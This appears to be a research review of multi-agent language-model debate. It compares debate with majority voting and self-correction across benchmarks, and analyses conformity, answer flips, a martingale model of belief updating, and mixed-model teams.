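An older experiment shows how easily a model could abandon a correct answer when asked to review it. In 2023, Huang and colleagues had models answer a question, criticize their answer and then answer again, with no outside information. GPT-3.5's score on 1,221 CommonsenseQA questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after the first review, so it must have abandoned at least about half of its correct answers. A second review raised the score only to 41.8%. On GSM8K, the first review lowered the score by less than one point.

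Huang and colleagues' explanation is that the wrong options often seem relevant to the question, so asking the model to look for problems pushes it towards another option. They inferred this from how the answers changed and did not test it by varying the options. The accuracy of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters fell from 64.0% to between 24.0% and 37.5%, depending on how the request was worded. The wording that reduced accuracy the most here reduced it the least on word problems.

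Earlier work reported a gain of about 15 points from self-correction on this dataset. The gain arose because the program stopped the review as soon as the answer was right. Huang and colleagues reproduced the effect, raising GPT-3.5's score to 89.7%. Guessing explains most of the gain, since a program that replaced each wrong answer with up to two random picks from the remaining options, stopping when one was right, would score 87.9%.

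The collapse is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo each lost only 2.5 points after one review, or five questions out of 200. The experiment also bears only indirectly on debate, because a model reviewing its own answer doesn't see answers from other agents.

### Ending a debate by vote or by consensus

Kaesberg and colleagues compared ways to end a debate. They report that voting beat consensus by 13.2 points on reasoning tasks, and consensus beat voting by 2.8 points on knowledge tasks. The agents had already debated before they voted, so the result does not show that independent sampling beats debate on reasoning.

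Two of the three tasks, the murder mysteries and SQuAD 2.0, also account for almost all of the reasoning figure. SQuAD 2.0 asks questions about a passage, some of them unanswerable, and voting led there by 13.1 points. On StrategyQA, the only one of the three that draws on everyday knowledge, voting and consensus were almost level, and all scores were between 52% and 61%, not far above guessing.

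Consensus led voting by a small margin on MMLU, by 4.9 points on MMLU-Pro and by 1.3 on GPQA. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that repeated agreement catches individual errors on factual questions, while voting preserves several lines of reasoning. Their experiment did not test either mechanism. On MMLU, even debate with consensus scored only 0.9 points above a single reasoned answer.

### Product attributes, where debate came out ahead

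In *MADIAVE*, Huang and Caragea (2025) report that debate beat voting on a more practical kind of multiple-choice question. The model is given a product's picture, title and category and must infer a detail the listing doesn't state, such as the neckline of a dress or the room a curtain is meant for. On 1,610 products, GPT-4o scored 85.68% with one answer, 86.69% with a vote over ten answers, and 87.91% in a debate between two agents that answered five times each.

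The debate figure is too high because it equals the average of each product category's best score across debates of different lengths. For the debate in which both agents answered five times, another table lists 86.83%, although the category scores in that row average 87.2%. Depending on which figure is right, debate's lead over the vote shrinks from 1.2 points to between 0.1 and 0.5, or two to eight products. Five agents answering twice each, which also takes ten calls, scored 86.15%, slightly below the vote.

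Debate compares better in its shortest version, in which two agents each revise once. This version needed only four calls and scored 87.42%, above the vote over ten answers. Three runs of it averaged 87.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Huang and Caragea report no repeated runs of the vote, so debate's lead is only suggestive.

Discussion may help in this task because agents can point to evidence. In one debate between two different models, one agent called a pendant round and the other called it oval. The second agent noted that the pendant was taller than wide and that the title gave a single measurement, 23.25 millimeters. The first agent looked again and agreed. But when the same two models disagreed about whether a boot was ankle-high or knee-high, each switched to the other's answer, much like the agents in the question about having fun.

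Giving each method ten calls also doesn't equalize tokens, because debate prompts are longer. Huang and Caragea matched calls because they considered tokens hard to equalize in practice. One exchange raised GPT-4o's response time from 3.7 to 8.0 seconds. Ferreira and colleagues found that a debate on CommonsenseQA used 3.8 times as many total tokens as a vote over the same number of answers.

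## Does reading other answers correct more errors than it causes?

With equal compute, debate and voting usually score within a few points of each other, but the final scores don't show how individual answers change during debate. An agent that reads other agents' solutions may replace a wrong answer with a right one (a corrective flip) or a right answer with a wrong one (a harmful flip). Corrective flips have to outnumber harmful ones for the average agent to improve. Even then, the final vote may not improve, because agents that have all read the same messages tend to make the same mistakes.

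*Debate or Vote* presents a mathematical model in which changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong cancel out on average. The model is simple enough to work through by hand and gives a baseline for judging the experiments.

### Debate as a count of answers

In the model, each agent has a count for every possible answer. An agent with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a wrong one gives the right answer 60% of the time. Formally, agent $i$ has counts $\alpha_{i,t}^{(1)}, \dots, \alpha_{i,t}^{(K)}$ at round $t$ for $K$ possible answers. It first draws a set of answer probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to one. It then uses those probabilities to draw an answer. Averaged over both draws, the chance that its answer $y_{i,t}$ is $k$ is

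$$P(y_{i,t} = k) = \frac{\alpha_{i,t}^{(k)}}{\sum_j \alpha_{i,t}^{(j)}}.$$

The ratio of the counts sets how likely each answer is, and their total sets how hard the agent is to sway. In each round, the agent looks at the latest answers, including its own, and adds one to the matching count for each:

$$\alpha_{i,t} = \alpha_{i,t-1} + c_{i,t},$$

where $c_{i,t}$ lists how many agents gave each answer. A Bayesian reasoner would update in this way if every answer were a fresh piece of evidence. The written solutions play no part.

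For voting, the paper proves that even a small lead is enough if the group is large. Let $\Delta$ again be the right answer's lead over its strongest rival. If the number of agents $N$ exceeds $K/\Delta^2$, a vote over independent answers is wrong with probability at most

$$\exp\left(-\left(\Delta\sqrt{N/K} - 1\right)^2\right).$$

As $N$ grows, this bound approaches zero, even if the right answer's probability is well below half. However, the bound is very loose. For a 60–40 split between two answers, it applies only above 50 agents, and at 200 agents it guarantees only 63% accuracy, although the true accuracy is above 99%. It therefore can't predict the results of debates among three or five agents.

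The theorem about debate concerns an agent's belief in the right answer, $p$, which is the share of its total count $S$ that belongs to that answer. Suppose the agent reads $n$ answers from agents whose average belief equals its own. It can expect $np$ of those answers to be right, so its expected belief after the round is

$$\frac{Sp + np}{S + n} = p.$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, such as a gambler's money in a fair game. Another example is Pólya's urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a colored ball and puts it back with another of the same color. The share of red balls may rise or fall a lot, but its expected value never changes. Similarly, a debate may help or hurt on a given question, but the model predicts no average gain in an agent's accuracy.

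The condition on average beliefs holds when identical agents all read one another's answers. It also holds when an agent reads only its own previous answer, so the model predicts no gain from self-review either. The condition can fail when agents read only some of the other agents' answers, because they then see different evidence by chance.

### Why the vote can get worse while the agents stay the same

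In one example, five agents each start with a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for a single wrong one. A vote over their first answers is right 68.3% of the time, as in the earlier calculation for independent votes. Each agent then adds the five answers to its counts, which now total 10. The table shows what happens for each possible set of first answers.

| Right answers among the first five | Chance of this | Each agent's new belief | Chance that the next vote is right |
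|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30% | 16.3% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 40% | 31.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 50% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60% | 68.3% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 70% | 83.7% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 80% | 94.2% |
| Average, weighted by chance | – | 60% | 66.7% |

The average belief is still 60%, as the theorem requires, but the vote's chance of being right has fallen from 68.3% to 66.7%. Before the exchange, one agent's bad luck had no effect on the others. Afterwards all five share the same evidence, so an unlucky set of first answers misleads them all. Lucky sets don't make up for this, because having four right first answers instead of three raises the next vote's chance of being right by 15.4 points, while having two instead of three lowers it by 18.3.

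A second round lowers the vote's accuracy to 66.2%. Accuracy falls more when agents are easier to sway. With starting counts of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 3 and 2, one round lowers it to 64.6%. On a question where the counts favor the wrong answer by 3 to 2, the same exchange raises accuracy from 31.7% to 33.3%. Sharing answers weakens the vote's effect, so it hurts on questions the agents usually get right and helps slightly on those they usually get wrong.

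All these figures are calculated from the model, which assumes that agents respond only to how many peers gave each answer. Real agents could do better by recognizing sound reasoning, or worse by giving the majority more weight than the evidence justifies.

### Are the agents' scores really flat?

To check the theorem, *Debate or Vote* tracks the average accuracy of five agents over five rounds and describes the results as essentially flat. The table gives some of the Qwen2.5-7B figures, in percent, next to the paper's scores for an agent working alone.

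| Task | Alone | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 81.4 | 54.0 | 48.8 | 49.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 77.4 | 72.7 | 72.9 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 40.5 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| HellaSwag | 78.8 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 78.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 83.4 |

The last three rows fit the model well, but formal logic does not, because its accuracy falls in every round and ends nine points below round 1. The mathematical tasks are flat only from the second round on. The paper's notation assigns the independent answers to round 0, so the series seems to begin after the first exchange. By then the agents had already lost 27 points on arithmetic and ten on GSM8K. Harmful flips could explain these losses, but so could answers that were cut off or misformatted.

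A more direct test in the same paper supports the theorem better. It compared the agents' accuracy at one point in a debate on formal logic with their average accuracy over five runs of the next round from that point. In three rounds each with Qwen and Llama, the average was within 2.3 points of the earlier accuracy, and in five of the six cases it was slightly higher. These debates used sparse networks, where the theorem's condition doesn't strictly hold, so the result suggests that small violations of the condition matter little.

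In debates among small open models, Ferreira and colleagues found that corrective flips made up 7.6% of all pairs of an agent and a problem, and harmful flips 4.0%. The average agent's accuracy therefore rose by about 3.6 percentage points, which contradicts the prediction that the two kinds of flip would cancel out.

Ferreira and colleagues found that most of the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. They varied the length of the debate for ten teams of three different models each, and averaged the final vote's accuracy over arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA.

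| Exchanges before the vote | Answers generated | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 84.6 |
| 1 | 6 | 87.2 |
| 2 | 9 | 87.4 |
| 3 | 12 | 87.5 |
| 4 | 15 | 87.0 |

The team of only weak models gained most, rising from 61.5% to 74.2% after one exchange and then slipping back. On GSM8K, accuracy rose gradually from 93.2% after one exchange to 94.5% after four. These results are hard to explain if exchange never helps. But the first exchange also doubled the number of answers, and adding independent answers would have helped too. When Huang and colleagues added three independent answers to a three-answer vote on GSM8K, accuracy rose by 2.8 points, about as much as it did after the first exchange here.

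Evidence on free text is weaker. Ferreira and colleagues had agents write biographies of 40 computer scientists and used a panel of other models to check each claim against a reference article. Of the claims the panel could verify, 54.6% were correct when an agent wrote alone and 55.6% after a debate. This gain is much smaller than the eight points Du and colleagues measured with GPT-3.5 on the same kind of task.

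### Copying the majority can look like correction

A surplus of corrective flips doesn't show that agents are checking one another's reasoning. If the five agents from the earlier example, each right 60% of the time, all adopted the majority answer, an average of 19.0% of them would switch from wrong to right and 10.8% from right to wrong. The ratio would be nearly two corrective flips for each harmful one, close to what Ferreira and colleagues observed. The average agent's accuracy would rise from 60% to 68.3%, but the final vote would be exactly as accurate as a vote over the first answers.

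Copying can't overturn a majority. Ferreira and colleagues found that debates among copies of one model overturned 42.9% of wrong first majorities, and debates in mixed teams overturned 63.7%. These rates could reflect real correction, but chance can overturn majorities too. In the worked example, where agents ignore all reasoning, 44.5% of wrong majorities turn right after one round, while 22.9% of right ones turn wrong. Right majorities are more than twice as common there, so the debate still loses more right majorities than it gains. Ferreira and colleagues don't report how many right majorities their debates lost, so we can't tell whether the overturned majorities were a net benefit.

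Neither random redrawing nor pure copying explains both of their findings by itself. Random redrawing would produce equal numbers of corrective and harmful flips, and pure copying would never overturn a majority. Agents that partly copy and partly vary at random could produce the observed pattern, as could agents that sometimes recognize a better argument. The strongest evidence for recognition is still the experiment in which Du and colleagues hid the reasoning and debate lost most of its advantage.

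### Ten agents and three kinds of revision

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, designed an experiment to separate the effect of reading peers' answers from the effect of trying again. Teams of ten copies of one small model answered a question, revised their answers twice and then voted. In the debates, each agent saw the other nine agents' answers and shortened versions of their reasoning. In a self-correction control, agents got the same request to revise but saw only their own previous answer. In a third condition, agents read solutions to unrelated problems, to test whether the extra text alone affects the result.

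The questions came from GSM-Hard, a version of GSM8K with larger and more unusual numbers, and from five difficult MMLU subjects, including college physics and formal logic. The table gives percentages, and its first two columns of figures show how often agents in the last round of debate gave up a right answer and how often they corrected a wrong one.

| Model and task | Right answers lost | Wrong answers repaired | Average agent, debate | Vote, debate | Average agent, self-correction | Vote, self-correction |
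|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM-Hard | 6.9 | 18.8 | 56.1 | 58.8 | 54.0 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM-Hard | 10.9 | 8.0 | 36.9 | 39.3 | 32.2 | 41.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B, GSM-Hard | 70.0 | 10.7 | 14.4 | 20.7 | 37.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 12.9 | 18.9 | 59.9 | 60.7 | 62.2 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 21.4 | 15.8 | 43.8 | 45.0 | 42.4 | 47.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU | 14.8 | 17.7 | 59.0 | 62.0 | 63.5 | 65.3 |

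In three of the six rows, the average agent was more accurate after debate than after self-correction, but the vote after debate was less accurate in all three. With Llama on GSM-Hard, for example, debating agents were 4.7 points more accurate individually, but voting added only 2.4 points to their average accuracy, compared with 8.8 for self-correcting agents. This is the same effect as in the worked example. The differences between the two votes were not statistically significant for Llama, so the pattern across models is stronger evidence than this one case.

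The rates of loss and repair are easy to misread, because they apply to different groups of answers. With Qwen on MMLU, agents repaired 18.9% of wrong answers and lost only 12.9% of right ones, which sounds like progress. But about 60% of the answers were right. Out of 100 answers, the agents would therefore lose about 7.7 right ones and repair about 7.6 wrong ones. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the weak team result in such cases to voting, which they say cancels the gains made by individual agents. Here there was almost no individual gain to cancel. In general, exchange raises the average agent's accuracy only while that accuracy is below

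$$\frac{\text{repair rate}}{\text{repair rate} + \text{loss rate}},$$

which is 59% in this case. Stronger agents have more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to repair, so their repair rate has to be higher relative to their loss rate. At 80% accuracy, it has to be more than four times the loss rate.

Ministral's drop in accuracy on GSM-Hard seems to have a different cause. Long prompts probably make this model worse at arithmetic, whatever they contain. In debate, agents abandoned 70% of their right answers, and the team's accuracy fell from 27.7% before debate to 20.7% after it. Self-correction succeeded where debate failed in 100 cases, and in 56 of those most of the agents had been right at the start. Reading unrelated solutions also lowered accuracy, with the final vote correct 31.3% of the time, compared with 48.3% for self-correction.

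The self-correction results are impressive, but the first prompt was unusually restrictive, telling agents to be concise and use at most four lines. A single Qwen agent solved only 25.6% of GSM-Hard this way. With more room and a request to check its work, one agent reached 43.5%. Part of the gain from revising may therefore come from working the problem out in full, which would explain why self-correction helped here after failing in earlier studies. Bertalanič and Fortuna also did not test a vote over 30 fresh answers, the total number each team generated.

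### How much of this is conformity?

An agent conforms when it adopts its peers' answer because they hold it, whatever their reasons. Bertalanič and Fortuna report that agents adopt the most common answer among their peers at rates of up to 85.5%. This overstates conformity because the measure appears to count any agent whose answer matches the most common one, even if the agent held that answer all along. When agents read solutions to unrelated four-option questions, the reported rate was still about 25%, which is what chance matches would give. In a test with a reasoning model, the reported rate was 97.4%, although only 2.2% of agents changed their answer in the last round.

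Rising agreement is better evidence of conformity. On GSM-Hard, the average share of Qwen agents that gave the team's most common answer rose from 58.4% to 83.5% during debate, but only to 73.0% with self-correction. On the MMLU questions, 87.2% agreed before any exchange, so conformity explains little of the final 90.1%. When each agent read answers from two peers instead of nine, agreement fell but accuracy stayed about the same, consistent with the earlier results on sparse networks.

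Debate also left fewer right answers to choose from. At the end of the debates on GSM-Hard, at least one of the ten Qwen agents had the right answer on 64.5% of questions, compared with 70.3% after self-correction. Bertalanič and Fortuna emphasize the gap between this figure and the vote's accuracy, which they treat as a sign that conforming agents discard good answers. However, a wide gap mostly shows that the agents still disagree, and on the MMLU questions it was wider after self-correction than after debate for all three models.

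Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model, conformed more, though the test was smaller. Its teams reached 96.5% agreement on GSM-Hard, and no team changed its answer between the last two rounds. Debate scored 58.6%, lower than self-correction at 63.0%.

The reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, gave the most encouraging result for debate. On 100 MMLU questions, a vote on the first answers scored 86%, compared with 87% after self-correction and 90% after debate. In the first exchange, 3.3% of agents switched from wrong to right and 0.6% from right to wrong. On GSM-Hard, debate scored one point below the first vote. Each task had only a single run of 100 questions, so neither difference is reliable, but models that reason at length before answering may be less likely to abandon a right answer after reading others.

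Conformity is easier to isolate when the experimenter chooses the peers' answers. In *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), Estornell and Liu picked a target answer at random for each question and prompted some of 11 agents to argue for it, while the others argued for a different one. The more of the 11 responses supported the target, the more often a model that read them all gave the target as its answer. The target's correctness can't explain this trend, because the target was chosen at random.

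Their theory predicts a stronger pull towards the majority than *Debate or Vote* does. It assumes that a model first infers an underlying idea, $\theta$, from everything in its prompt and then answers according to that idea. For a question $x$ and peer responses $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the weight of each idea is proportional to

$$P(\theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta).$$

The question contributes one factor and each response contributes another, so repeated responses can outweigh the question. Suppose the question favors the right idea by 20 to 1, and each of eight wrong responses favors the same mistaken idea by only 1.5 to 1. Multiplied together, the responses favor the mistaken idea by about 26 to 1, which is enough to outweigh the question. This calculation wrongly treats eight copies of one mistake as eight separate pieces of evidence. Estornell and Liu prove that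 a single idea comes to determine the next answer as similar responses accumulate, and that expected accuracy falls as more agents share a misconception.

### Rules that protect good answers

If exchanging answers is neutral by default, a debate needs some bias towards right answers to improve accuracy. *Debate or Vote* tests two rules that use the majority answer as a stand-in for the right one. Under the first, an agent whose answer matched the last round's majority keeps it. Under the second, each agent adopts the majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise writes a new one. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in percent after five rounds. For comparison, it includes the experiment that used the answer key to freeze right answers, which no real system could do.

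| Task | Ordinary debate | Keep majority answers | Adopt the majority 30% of the time | Freeze right answers | Vote over first answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic expressions | 67.0 | 89.0 | 90.0 | 94.0 | 99.0 |
| GSM8K | 83.3 | 91.3 | 91.3 | 96.7 | 94.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 84.3 | 85.0 | 85.3 | 89.3 | 83.0 |
| Average of seven tasks | 70.8 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 82.9 | 76.9 |

Both practical rules recover most of the accuracy that debate had lost, but on average they remain slightly below the vote. This is expected, because both rely on the majority. In the worked example with two possible answers, agents that keep majority answers can never overturn a majority, so the final vote stays at 68.3% however long they debate. The rule protects correct majorities, but it also gives up most of the chance to correct a wrong one.

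Freezing right answers shows how much debate could gain if agents never abandoned them. The paper presents this as an upper bound that always beats the vote, but on arithmetic it scores five points below the vote. A likely reason is that freezing begins only after the first exchange, when agents have already abandoned many right answers.

Estornell and Liu edit the responses before other agents read them. They drop responses that are too similar to others, keep those most relevant to the question, and have a model list and correct the errors in each remaining response. On high-school questions from MMLU, a single GPT-3.5 agent scored 73%, while six agents scored 74% after ordinary debate and 79% with all three changes. Llama 3 improved from 33% to 48% on arithmetic, but Mistral gained almost nothing on either task. Some of the changes lowered accuracy when used alone. Correcting each response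 takes several extra model calls, and Estornell and Liu did not compare their method with a vote that used the same number of calls, so the added computation may account for part of the gain.

### Training a model to debate

Ordinary models learn to solve problems alone, and nothing in that training rewards them for telling a peer's good argument from a bad one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, train this skill directly. They begin by adding a term to the counting model for what an agent concludes from examining the arguments, which they call private critique. In each round, the agent's counts then grow by

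$$w_i\,c_{i,t} + \beta_{i,t-1},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight the agent gives to its peers' answers and $\beta_{i,t-1}$ is the critique's contribution. If critique favors the right answer more strongly than the agent's current belief does, the expected belief rises and is no longer a martingale.

Suppose the five agents from the worked example each give their own critique as much weight as all five answers together, and the critique puts 90% of that weight on the right answer. Their expected belief in the right answer rises from 60% to 70% after one round, 74% after two and about 76% after three. The gains shrink because each round's evidence is added to a larger total and so moves the agents less.

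Meanwhile the agents' answers become more alike. Liu and colleagues express this as an effective number of voters,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ measures the correlation between agents' answers. In the original example without critique, $\rho$ is 0.05 after one round, so five agents count as about 4.2 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5 they would count as fewer than two. Shrinking gains and growing similarity together could explain why debates so often improve after the first exchange and then stall or decline.

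During training, the model answers each mathematics problem eight times, and the program keeps problems with a mix of right and wrong answers. It picks two of the solutions, either at random or to represent the two most common answers, and puts them into a new prompt. When it uses the two most common answers, it shuffles their order so the model can't learn simply to pick the first. The model reads both solutions and writes new ones. Reinforcement learning rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones, in both the first attempts and the new solutions.

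Liu and colleagues applied this to three Qwen models with three to eight billion parameters and compared them with models trained the usual way, on single attempts. In tests on competition mathematics with five agents and one exchange, the debate-trained models consistently scored higher. They also got better at solving problems alone, so part of the improvement comes from better first answers, which would also help a vote. Training improved debate itself only to the extent that the exchange now increases accuracy over a vote on those first answers by more than it did before.

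## Does debate work better when the agents differ?

Most of the debates described so far were between copies of one model. Supporters of debate can object that this is a poor test, because copies share the same knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes.

Agents can differ in at least four ways. A team can use different models, which bring different knowledge and tend to fail on different questions. Copies of one model can have different personas, which are characters or professions assigned in the prompt. A persona may change how an agent approaches a question, but it adds no knowledge. Agents can also use different sampling temperatures, which only change how widely each agent's answers vary. Finally, the program can choose varied starting answers, so that the agents consider a rare answer they might otherwise never see, though this doesn't make them better at recognizing whether it is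 right.

### A discussion among three models

*ReConcile* (Chen, Saha and Bansal, 2023) puts ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude 2 in one discussion. Each agent gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence score from 0 to 1. In the next round, each agent sees all the answers, grouped by conclusion, with their explanations and confidence scores. If the benchmark comes with human explanations, the prompt also includes, for each of the other agents, four solved questions that the agent got wrong at first but right after seeing a human explanation. These examples show what convinces that agent. The discussion ends when all agents agree, or after three rounds.

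The team's answer is a weighted vote,

$$\arg\max_a \sum_i f(p_i)\,\mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where $p_i$ is agent $i$'s confidence and $f$ turns it into a weight. Models report high confidence almost all the time, so $f$ stretches the top of the scale. A confidence of 1.0 has a weight of 1, 0.95 has 0.8, 0.85 has 0.5 and 0.75 only 0.3. One fully confident agent therefore outvotes two that agree with each other at 0.75.

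The table gives accuracy in percent on 100 questions per benchmark. The date questions require the model to work out a calendar date from a short description.

| Benchmark | Claude 2 alone | Best debate among copies | Vote over nine ChatGPT answers | ReConcile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 73.7 | 71.3 | 74.7 | 79.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 66.7 | 68.3 | 73.3 | 74.7 |
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 83.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 |
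| AQuA | 60.3 | 65.3 | 62.7 | 66.0 |
| Date questions | 78.7 | 75.3 | 70.3 | 86.7 |

The mixed team beat every debate among copies. It also did so on the full test sets for StrategyQA (78.4% to 71.4%) and the date questions (84.5% to 72.4%), so the small samples don't explain the result. Its lead over the vote is harder to interpret, because all nine votes came from ChatGPT. On the date questions, a single answer from Claude 2 was eight points better than that vote, so part of ReConcile's 16-point lead there may come from having Claude 2 on the team.

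When Chen, Saha and Bansal replaced the three models with three copies of ChatGPT, accuracy on StrategyQA fell from 79.0% to 72.2%. No other change to the system lowered accuracy as much. The three models' individual ability explains little of this drop, since their first answers averaged 72.1%, only about one point above ChatGPT's. Their explanations also differed more from one another than the copies' did, by a standard measure of text similarity.

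Discussion seemed to help. A weighted vote over the three first answers scored 74.3% on StrategyQA, and two rounds of discussion raised that to 79.0%, though the second figure draws on up to nine answers. ReConcile was also given the solved examples, which the ChatGPT vote lacked. Without them it scored 74.5%, level with that vote. But it still did very well on the date questions, where it had no such examples.

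Zhang and colleagues' comparison of five debate designs mostly favored voting, but they also found that combining different models improved existing debate designs. In their variant, Heter-MAD, an agent can draw on the output of several underlying models. The improvement doesn't show that the discussion caused the gain, because a mixed team can also improve a vote.

### The same team without the discussion

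Suppose two models are right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question and a third is right only 20% of the time. If we pick one model at random and take a majority vote over nine of its answers, the vote is right 66% of the time on average, because it is almost always wrong when we pick the third model. A majority vote over three answers from each model is right 78% of the time. If the weak model varies from question to question, mixing the models therefore adds 12 points without any exchange of messages.

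A mixed debate therefore has to beat a vote over the same number of answers from the same models. Ferreira and colleagues made this comparison for 80 teams of three models each, drawn from 19 small open models. No team had two members from the same developer and generation. In the debates, each model answered once and revised twice, for a total of nine answers per team. In the votes, each model answered three times independently, which also gave nine.

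Averaged over arithmetic, GSM8K, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, debate scored 88.4% and voting 89.4%. Debate was 1.04 points lower, with a 95% interval from 0.52 to 1.61, and 0.93 points lower on a second set of problems. Its losses were small, at 1.61 points on CommonsenseQA, 1.45 on arithmetic and 1.10 on GSM8K, and it tied with voting on MMLU. Debate scored higher than voting in 83 of the 320 pairings of a team with a task, and the median difference was zero.

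Each team's accuracy depended far more on its members than on how it combined their answers. In this table, strong models averaged at least 85% on three of the benchmarks when working alone, weak models averaged less than 60%, and middling models fell in between.

| Members of the team | Debate (%) | Vote (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong | 93.7 | 93.2 | +0.4 |
| Two strong, one weak | 91.7 | 92.2 | −0.6 |
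| Three middling | 87.0 | 88.2 | −1.2 |
| Two middling, one weak | 84.9 | 87.1 | −2.2 |
| One middling, two weak | 80.8 | 83.7 | −2.9 |
| Three weak | 75.6 | 76.7 | −1.1 |

Debate did reliably better only for teams made up entirely of strong agents, and by less than half a percentage point. This fits the idea that agents need some ability of their own to benefit from reading others' responses, but the advantage is too small to be strong evidence for it.

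Ferreira and colleagues also tested five-agent teams that used four models, one of them twice. These debates scored about the same as votes over 15 answers. On MMLU, the teams that used their weakest model twice beat the vote by 2.8 points, the clearest win for mixed debate in the study. But this result comes from one of 20 combinations of team type and task, so it needs to be replicated.

Mixed teams of weak and middling models sometimes beat their best member by ten points or more. In the 19 cases where this happened, debate beat the best member by an average of 13.5 points, while voting beat it by 16.4. Weighting each vote by its model's solo accuracy raised voting's average lead over three-model debates to 1.35 points. The same weights gave the same lead on the second set of problems, so the improvement did not come from fitting the weights to the test questions.

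These debates used the procedure of Du and colleagues, without ReConcile's confidence weights or solved examples, so the result doesn't refute ReConcile. But it does show why a vote over nine ChatGPT answers was the wrong comparison for a team that included Claude 2.

### A strong agent among weaker ones

Differences in ability may also do harm. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed teams of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and the older Mistral 7B. Alone, these models scored 82.6%, 55.6% and 34.0% on MMLU, respectively. The table compares a vote over the three agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of revision. Debate generated three times as many answers, so its losses are more striking than they would be if both methods had generated the same number.

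| Team | CommonsenseQA (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
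| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |

On CommonsenseQA, debate lowered the score of every team, including teams made up of copies of one model. Debate also lowered the MMLU score of the team of one GPT-4o-mini and two Mistral agents by seven points. However, the votes of the two weaker Mistral agents had already put that team 17 points below GPT-4o-mini's solo score before any discussion.

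Wynn and colleagues emphasize that debate can hurt even when strong models outnumber weak ones. The clearest case is a team of two Llama agents and one Mistral agent, which lost 6.8 to 8.2 points on each benchmark. Teams of three Llama agents also lost 3.4 to 4.4 points, so the weaker member may explain only part of the loss. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4o-mini, the strongest model. When two GPT-4o-mini agents debated with one weaker agent, five of the six changes were losses, but none exceeded 2.2 points, which is about the size of the standard errors.

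One of the starting scores also looks too high. A vote among one GPT-4o-mini agent and two Mistral agents that each solve only 34% of GSM8K problems alone should score about 68% if their errors are independent and ties break at random. The reported 90.2% suggests that ties went to GPT-4o-mini's answer, which wouldn't reliably happen in an ordinary vote.

Discussion helped some teams with a single strong member, presumably because the weaker agents adopted its answers. With one agent of each kind, accuracy rose by 5.6 points on MMLU and 3.4 on GSM8K. But GPT-4o-mini alone would have scored higher on both. When five mixed teams that included GPT-4o-mini were tested on three benchmarks, debate beat a single GPT-4o-mini answer only once, by 1.4 points.

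Agents in these debates gave up right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones, whereas Ferreira and colleagues counted nearly two corrections for every right answer abandoned. The newer reasoning models in the larger study may be better at keeping a right answer. In the tests by Wynn and colleagues, an agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when neither peer shared it. Agents told that they would earn a payoff only for correct answers didn't abandon right answers significantly less often, and in many cases they did so more often.

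ReConcile avoided most of this risk on StrategyQA, where its three members started with scores within three points of one another. In another test, Chen, Saha and Bansal combined GPT-4 with weaker models and raised its StrategyQA score from 75.6% when working alone to 87.7%, so weaker peers don't always make a strong agent less accurate. But three copies of GPT-4 reached 83.7% by debating, so about two-thirds of that gain didn't require different models.

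### Personas and temperature

Personas are a cheap way to make copies of a model differ, since they need only a line in each prompt. Ferreira and colleagues tested 50 deliberately extreme ones, including a Soviet-era bureaucrat, a street-smart gambler and a Zen master who speaks in koans. To measure how different they were, they took the model's internal representation of each description and calculated the similarity of every pair. The determinant of the resulting table gives one number for the whole team. For two personas with similarity $s$ it is

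$$1 - s^2,$$

which is 0.19 for a close pair with a similarity of 0.9 and 0.75 for a pair at 0.5. For each of 23 models, they ranked all 19,600 possible trios and tested 11 of them, from the most alike to the most different. The table gives the average change from a debate without personas, in percentage points.

| Task | Most similar personas | Most different personas |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −4.3 | −2.7 |
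| MMLU | −4.2 | −1.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | −7.3 | −4.4 |

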